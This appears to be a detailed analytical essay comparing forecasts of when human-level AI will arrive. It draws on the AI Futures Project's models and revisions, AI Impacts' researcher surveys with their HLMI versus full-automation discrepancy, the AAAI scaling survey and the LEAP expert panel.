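A few forecasters publish a whole probability distribution, explain how they arrived at it and revise it in public, whereas a vote in a forum poll gives only a single date without reasons. The AI Futures Project does this most fully. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative.

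### The project's milestones

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of more precise milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the main ones roughly as follows.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automate AI research, with judgment about what to study that matches the top human researcher's |
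| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the project does use "AGI", in charts of its past forecasts, it means top-expert-dominating AI. This comes closest to what the summit's leaders forecast, but it leaves out physical work, which their definition included, and requires AI as good as the top experts, which theirs did not. These differences could easily account for a gap of a year or two between the two sets of dates.

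### From trends to dates

The project's original method starts from coding time horizons, which the independent testing organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. The simplest forecast extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then

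months remaining = *d* × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody had measured the requirement. On a steady trend, the change removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, which shortens his forecast by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

The full model expresses the required ability as "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. It then projects the growth of computing power and research staff, and adds the speed-up from AI that helps to build better AI. It also assumes that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, on the grounds that AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo replaced this assumption with steady doubling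 in December 2025, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted something better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and added two other methods. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

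5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

The inputs are very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff estimated an average of 4 in a survey, though they may well overestimate. If the other inputs stay the same, the formula predicts an automated coder in May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

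The revenue method relies on a past pattern: the leading developer's revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. The forecasters guess how much the leading company would earn once it had an automated coder, then use that figure to estimate the capability required and the date it would be reached. They allow for slower growth because Anthropic's revenue probably can't keep rising tenfold each year, as it has recently.

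Each forecaster then weights the three methods. Kokotajlo's inputs produced nearly the same date from all three. He took this as some reason for confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because he guessed the inputs for each method himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

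After the automated coder, the next step is "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model estimates how fast AI acquires it and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work. Once AI matches the best human researcher, further progress depends mainly on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs and taste as the only source of improvement, this happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Some simulated runs therefore reach superintelligence within months, while others stall until companies build much more computing capacity.

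The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgment to get their published forecasts. In January 2026, Lifland's date for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the original year partly because he still thought it the most likely and partly because changing it would have been annoying.

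Both forecasters then moved their medians for AGI later, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. These changes came more from corrections to the model than from news about AI. With Lifland's inputs, the new model predicted full coding automation about five years later than one version of the old model had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress. The old version's estimate was too high because it ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug.

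In 2026 the forecasts for an automated coder moved back again.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (median) | late 2029 | early 2032 | none yet |
| April 2026 (median) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none yet |
| August 2026 (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 (10% to 90%) | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

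The forecasters made the April change mostly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. In August, Kokotajlo moved the model's date another month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, according to the updated estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

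The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Before then, the forecasters had not settled whether to assume this, and some made assumptions that differed from those implied by the project's documents. The forecasts may therefore have shifted during 2026 partly because the question changed.

The summit's leaders gave a median of 2033 when they answered their survey in February. At that time, the midpoint between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians was about the start of 2033. The match may be a coincidence, since the definitions differed, but many of the leaders had probably read the project's work. If their forecasts have since changed along with the project's, 2033 no longer reflects what they think.

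### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the project's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

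The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 (80% of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

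The forecasters kept the old model but discarded every simulated run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. The median was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

It is hard to know how much weight this deserves. An event that had less than a 4% chance under the model may mean that AI is moving faster than anyone thought, but it may also mean that the model is wrong, and the surviving runs all come from that model. The forecasters looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusion. Some of the simpler extrapolations also use Anthropic's own data, so a bias in those data would shift several of the dates together. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter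 urgent. They warned that there might be mistakes but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to extending METR's evidence about the automation of AI research to other fields. People with long timelines often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but think that expertise in other fields will need data that takes time to collect, so the METR report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspected that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was closer to the project's view. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and thought that much of the change in people's views should have come months earlier.

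### Planning for a wide range of dates

A single forecaster's range is usually more useful for planning than their median. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 ranges for superintelligence each covered well over a century. Ranges like these are very lopsided. Lifland's August range for an automated coder starts two and a half years before his median and ends four decades after it.

Kokotajlo's January forecast for top-expert-dominating AI peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. The probability was 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term was the most likely, but planning only for that term would have meant ignoring almost two thirds of the probability.

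Someone with a distribution like this has broad timelines, rather than short or long ones. Disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to broaden them further, since it would be odd to assume that everyone on the other side is wrong. Broad timelines don't justify planning around whichever plausible date is most convenient, or waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until the AI has arrived.

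The practical consequences are clearest for slow projects, such as writing a book or founding a research field. If a project is worth *V* when it pays off in time and nothing otherwise, then

expected value = *V* × (1 − chance that AI arrives first)

With a 20% chance of AI within five years, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value. With Kokotajlo's January median, about five years away, it keeps half, so it should still be the better choice if it is more than twice as valuable as the best quick alternative. Value falls much faster under the November forecasts. A project that pays off at the start of 2028 keeps only 35% to 65% of its value if the deadline is top-expert-dominating AI.

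Late arrival also changes which projects are worth doing. By 2035 there may be different governments, leading AI companies and technical methods, so plans that depend on today's conditions could be useless. Training people and building institutions would have had time to produce results.

One objection is that people who work on AI safety should still concentrate on early dates. If AI comes soon, the danger is greater and fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's work matters more. Work on early scenarios also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project achieves little if AI comes in three years. This argument is good for many individuals but weaker for a funder, who can support both kinds of work and needs the whole distribution to decide how to divide the money.

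### Ege Erdil and Dwarkesh Patel

Some published forecasts put human-level AI later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion on 27 November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

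Erdil said that the difference between his 2040 median and Kokotajlo's much earlier dates comes mainly from the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient without more computing power or real-world data, and this feedback continues for a very long time before it runs out. Erdil thought the evidence was too thin to be confident of that. He still expected significant progress in the near future, and for 2027 he predicted AI that could beat any game on the Steam store and robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed. Despite their different dates, he and Kokotajlo agreed on a lot, including that probabilities of 20% and 50% were not hugely different and that either would justify serious preparation.

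Patel, who hosts the podcast, had changed his mind two weeks earlier. Before the summer, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence came from inside AI companies such as Anthropic, where Claude was leading more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

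Patel's main argument was an analogy with mathematics, where AI had gone in about three years from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems by persisting and combining ideas from many areas, without inventing new theories. Patel thinks this approach matters even more in AI research, because companies mostly want training methods that work and don't much care whether anyone understands why. The analogy has a weak point, since testing a training method can take far more computing power than checking a proof. His change of mind is still notable because he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn limited its usefulness, as he recalled in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

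### Why a few forecasters can't speak for longtermists

None of these forecasters published their views on the long-run future with their forecasts. The biographies in *AI 2027* list jobs and forecasting records. Lifland has run a poll on the EA Forum and another author, Thomas Larsen, worked at MIRI, so the project clearly belongs to the part of the AI safety world that overlaps with longtermism. But a person can worry about AI safety without being a longtermist. It is reasonable to call Kokotajlo and Lifland longtermist forecasters by association. There is less reason to count Erdil or Patel, so their dates are better treated as outside comparisons.

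Even if all these forecasters were longtermists, there would be very few of them, and their forecasts are not independent. The six people who wrote the November update work together and share a model. In the history of his forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in January, Lifland recalled that in 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought AI safety attracted people who held them. By mid-2024, his AGI median had moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he had been spending time with such people. They may have had good arguments, but counting his forecast and theirs separately would count some of the same reasons twice.

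Their dates also refer to different things. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition sounds like the summit's but excludes most physical work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Neither forecast includes a median, and no conversion between them would be reliable.

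The most striking dates reach the most people, and a longtermist who privately expects human-level AI in 2045 is unlikely to make the news. In January 2026 several newspapers implied that the *AI 2027* team had been confident about 2027, and some attributed dates to Kokotajlo that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year", the early end of a range.

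## Surveys of published AI researchers

Most AI researchers have never published a forecast or attended a summit on existential risk. The best evidence of what they expect comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues, regardless of their interest in AI risk or the far future.

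The newest survey results appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the researchers' answers to December 2024, more than a year before the summit's leaders gave theirs. At the time, the researchers expected AI to first solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones.

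People usually quote forecasts from the 2023 wave, which was larger (2,778 respondents). Those forecasts are now three years old, and judging by the newer report's title, researchers seem to expect earlier dates now. The 2023 wave is also well known for giving two very different dates, 2047 and 2116, for what sounds like nearly the same event.

### Who received the survey

The sampling frame for the 2023 survey was everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers, or 92%, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). An outsider could rebuild most of this list from the published papers, but could not do the same for the summit's guest list. The sampling frame leaves out people who build AI without publishing, including many engineers at AI companies.

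AI Impacts first tested the effect of payment by drawing two random groups of 1,003 people from the list and offering money to only one of them. After comparing the response rates, it offered everybody $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Payment gives people with no particular interest in the future of AI a reason to answer.

About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 15% answered at least one question, and 95% of those finished the survey. The earlier waves were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, when the survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Adding four venues in 2023 made no notable difference to the opinions reported.

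### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asks about human-level AI in two ways, with each respondent randomly assigned to one. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

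Full automation of labour concerns jobs rather than tasks. It arrives once it is possible to build machines that outperform people in every occupation, and at a lower cost. The rule about juries also applies here, but the assumption about scientific activity does not. Both questions include the summit survey's instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

| | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
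|---|---|---|
| Answers in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance, 2023 wave | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 wave | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 wave | 2060 | 2164 |

The summit's definition of AGI is closer in wording to full automation of labour than to HLMI, because it also counts jobs and doesn't set aside disruptions to science. Even so, people usually compare the summit's median of 2033 with the HLMI date of 2047. The summit's definition is easier to satisfy than full automation in one important way, because it requires only 90% of roles, whereas the researchers had to think about the last job. Nobody knows what date the researchers would have given for 90%.

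The HLMI date barely changed between the 2016 wave (2061) and the 2022 wave (2060). The time remaining fell from 45 years to 37 by the figures first reported in Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gave the 2022 date as 2059. Only a year later, the date had moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime.

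Researchers' forecasts for specific achievements changed much less. Across the 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. So the 13-year drop probably reflects a change in researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than in their views of particular obstacles.

Some of the 2023 answers are also inconsistent with each other. The researchers put AI that solves long-standing mathematical problems 27 years away, but HLMI only 24 years away. HLMI would beat people at every task, and human mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so HLMI should not arrive before AI that can solve them.

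### From three numbers to a curve

Half of the respondents, again chosen at random, gave the number of years within which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone arriving (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labour (the fixed-years format).

In both formats each person supplies three points, each a time paired with a probability. To compare people who answered in different formats, the analysts turn each set of points into a full curve that gives a probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, which often serves as a model of waiting times because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of late ones. Its shape depends on two numbers, *k* and *θ*:

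F(*t*) = (1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)) ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

Here F(*t*) is the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points, so the analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that make the squared errors as small as possible:

minimise Σ (*p*ᵢ − F(*t*ᵢ))²

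The median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years closely matches the forecast of someone who gave all three answers. It gives about a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50.

The analysts then average everybody's curves, year by year:

F̄(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ Fⱼ(*t*)

The headline date of 2047 is the year in which this average of the researchers' distributions reaches 50%, whereas the summit's 2033 is the median of its guests' individual medians. The researchers who answered in years make a closer comparison, because the summit also asked for a year. Their median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043, and for full automation of labour it was 70 years, or 2093.

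Forecasts depend heavily on the question format. For HLMI, the pooled curve reached 50% after 17 years among researchers who answered in years, and after 34 years among those who answered in percentages. Earlier waves showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The summit asked for answers in years, which tends to produce earlier dates, and the researchers' answers suggest that this choice could matter about as much as whom the organisers invited.

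### Sixty-nine years apart

The researchers forecast full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because if machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI, or sooner.

The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years. Differences in who answered cannot explain the gap, because respondents were assigned questions at random. Mowshowitz discussed the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

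Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that respondents expect a major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question tells them to ignore. This would need a very pessimistic group of researchers. By 2051 the pooled chance of HLMI was above 50%, while the pooled chance of full automation was only 20%. If *d* is the chance that a disruption prevents both, then

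(1 − *d*) × 0.5 ≤ 0.2, so *d* ≥ 0.6

The researchers would have to give at least a 60% chance of a disruption that severe by mid-century. Some may expect one, but it is hard to believe this view is typical.

People may also think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The survey contains some evidence against this. Respondents in the full-automation group named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. It was followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Healthcare includes a lot of hands-on work, but building and repair jobs were not in the top five. The summit's respondents, by contrast, worried about barbers and construction workers.

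The more promising explanation is that the earlier questions led respondents to give later dates for full automation. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. People who have just thought about the hardest cases will probably give a later date than people who have only read an abstract definition. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of respondents the same job questions before the HLMI question.

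Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. That would make their dates later, especially for whole occupations, where laws, unions and customers could slow adoption.

Whatever the cause, the gap is a serious problem for anyone quoting a single date for AI researchers. The leaders' 2033 and the researchers' 2047 are 14 years apart, while a change of wording within one random sample of researchers moved the answer by about five times as much. Quite possibly, the leaders would also have given a much later date if their survey had asked about every occupation, after first asking about surgeons and truck drivers.

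### One answer from two questions

News reports have mostly dealt with the contradiction by leaving out the later date. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in 2024, found that the HLMI result had been far more widely reported than the one for full automation of labour. Grace had admitted to doing the same in her 2022 summary, where she described her HLMI figure as biased because it left out the other question.

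Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions. In the combined estimate, the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations reaches 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Combining the answers to the two questions makes sense if both describe the same event, because each wording presumably biases the answers and there is no strong reason to trust one over the other. But if they describe different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining them was an improvement.

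The combined dates also depend on whether analysts take the mean or the median of everyone's probabilities for each year. Earlier analyses took the mean, while Adamczewski took the median. If three researchers give chances of 2%, 5% and 80% for some year, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. With medians, a minority who expect human-level AI very early or very late has much less influence on the curve, so the group looks more certain than it does with means.

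| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The full-automation date here is 2110 rather than 2116 because it is Adamczewski's own calculation. In the last column, the combined 80% date is 2103, earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. Pooling two sets of answers couldn't do that under the same averaging method, so the change must come from using medians. The 2103 date is therefore less reliable than it looks, because Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, and picked it partly because it gives the same result whether one averages years or probabilities.

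The reanalysis also found a flaw in the gamma fitting. When a curve can't match all three points, minimizing squared error tends to produce one that fits two of them closely and misses the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through every point. This hardly changed the overall results, so the fitting doesn't explain the strange dates.

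### How far the researchers disagree

The researchers also disagree widely, which a single curve for the whole group does not show. The answers below are shown as entered, before any fitting or averaging.

| Question in the 2023 wave | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of full automation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
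| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of full automation within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

In the top row, at least 15% of the researchers asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, or by 2030. So a minority of published AI researchers already held a seven-year timeline more than two years before the summit, and for a definition at least as demanding as the summit's. Fewer than 15% of those asked about full automation can have given a date that early.

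The late answers vary even more. A few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, which is why analysts don't average the years directly.

One large group of researchers thinks full automation will almost certainly have happened by 2080 or 2100, while another thinks it almost certainly won't have. The average probability therefore mostly reflects the relative size of the two groups. A pooled 50% chance by 2116 doesn't mean that the typical researcher puts the chance at about 50% by that year.

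Even after combining both questions, the middle half of the researchers gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048. At the summit, the middle half of the median dates covered only five years. The two ranges measure different things, but it is fairly clear that the leaders agree with each other much more than AI researchers do.

The researchers may not realise this. When asked how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from a typical colleague's, only 10% chose "a lot", while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 44% chose "not much".

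### Are the respondents the right people?

Critics of the survey mainly worry that the people who reply are unusual and that they haven't thought much about the subject. Grace, who leads the project, answered both criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Grace pointed out that a 15% response rate is respectable for a mailing of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results imply a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. This is reassuring about AI Impacts' effort, but the sample could still be biased if the people who didn't respond hold different views. Because 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, a worst-case calculation like the one for the summit's guests would barely limit the true median.

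The case for relying on the survey depends on whether people's opinions affected their decision to reply. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Grace knew of a few researchers who refused because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might be 10% of those who didn't reply, but Grace thought that figure was too high.

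Even that figure would not matter much for the dates. Ten per cent of the missing researchers is about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone the emails reached. If every one of them would have given a very late date, and the other missing researchers resembled the respondents, then the true median would be at this point in the respondents' ranked answers:

0.5 / (1 − 0.085) ≈ 0.55

This figure is the 55th percentile instead of the 50th, which would move the date by a few years at most if respondents gave their HLMI forecasts in years. Grace's conclusion seems right, provided the remaining 90% stayed away for ordinary reasons such as being busy.

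Correcting for the differences in response rate that Grace could measure would, if anything, make the forecast dates earlier. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was, but that isn't direct evidence about dates.

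People who work on AI safety are probably more eager than average to respond, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But there can't be many of them in the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and not everyone with that interest works on safety.

The same number supports the other criticism, since it means that about nine in ten respondents had no special interest in the subject. Grace's main defence was that respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't inflate the risk estimate, but not that the dates are well considered. The matching medians could equally mean that most people who say 5% are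 giving a number that sounds suitably small.

The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. Someone who had already worked out a forecast should give roughly the same date whether the question mentions tasks or jobs. Knowing how to train a neural network is also different from knowing how fast the field will advance, which depends on money, chips and politics too. Grace accepted that there is little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable, and recommended treating them as rough estimates. She added that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

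### Doubts about scaling

Another survey often appears in arguments about timelines although it contains no dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in March 2025. As Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports, 76% of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. (The 2034 in the article's headline is not Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI.)

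The question was about a method rather than a date, so the 76% do not necessarily reject short timelines. A researcher who thinks that AGI needs one more important idea would be among them, whether they expect somebody to have it by 2029 or by 2090. Someone who believes that scaling will work could still have a long timeline, if they think the necessary chips and power stations will take decades to build.

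To get a date from such answers, one would need to know when people expect the missing ideas:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(current methods get there by *t*) + P(new methods get there first, by *t*)

The AAAI result bears only on the first term, and only loosely, because "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%. Companies also constantly change their training methods as they scale up, and the AI Futures Project's model assumes they will continue to. One of the summit's leaders could therefore agree with the 76% and still answer 2033.

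## Expert panels, superforecasters and forecasting platforms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and surveys about once a month, is a closer comparison to the summit than the surveys of AI researchers are, because its members and the leaders made their AGI forecasts within three months of each other. In the panel's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, 17 years later than the leaders' 2033. The panel's superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions, gave 2047.

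### Who is on the panel

The institute looked for prominent people because it wanted experts whom governments and business leaders would consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Experts | Main places the institute looked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy researchers | 119 | Institutions that lead the debate on AI policy |
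| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and employees of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of American economists, and conferences on the economics of AI |

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and 172 people whom other invitees recommended. Sixty of the 67 superforecasters it approached took part, as did about 1,400 members of the public.

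Only 280 (7%) of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's expanded lists for the four groups completed a survey. That is about half of AI Impacts' response rate, but LEAP takes much more time, at least half an hour every month for three years.

Longtermists, or at least people close to them, were more willing than most to make that commitment. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. They counted anyone who had received funding from the movement, endorsed it or identified with it, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk. Many of the summit's guests would have met this definition. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, also helped pay for LEAP.

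To correct for this, the institute weighted the answers to match the people it had set out to invite. This cut the share with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, but the panel's overall forecasts hardly changed. If those respondents had all been among the panelists expecting the fastest progress, more than halving their weight should have slowed the forecasts noticeably. So they probably didn't differ greatly from the other experts, at least on the questions in the first three waves, which covered subjects such as electricity use and new drugs.

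But the same weighting doubled the influence of staff at the top AI companies, from 8% to 16%, so the two changes may have partly offset each other. A separate AGI date for respondents with ties to effective altruism would be useful to compare with the summit's.

### The same people, asked again

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, whereas most surveys of AI timelines question different people each time, so a change in their median may only mean that different people answered. In LEAP's first wave, in mid-2025, and in its eighth, panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale ran from 5 (a leading brand of windscreen wiper) to 10 (the rise of humans), with 8 being a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50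 to 7.89.

These are modest changes for nine months in which AI improved quickly, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. New members can't have caused the rise, but the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and people who leave a panel may differ from those who stay.

Each wave has its own theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, which was about AI's role in AI development. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, which was about catastrophes and other harms. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and there are prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster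 spent 90.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which most of the polls and surveys of longtermists did not require. Those who expected rapid progress by 2030 pointed to the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, and to AI that helps build better AI. Those who expected slow progress thought that energy would run short, or that current language models would have to be replaced with something fundamentally different. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Unlike a median, these explanations can show whether two people who forecast the same date did so for the same reasons.

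### Two definitions of AGI

The summit's organisers and the institute both used the term AGI, but they defined it quite differently.

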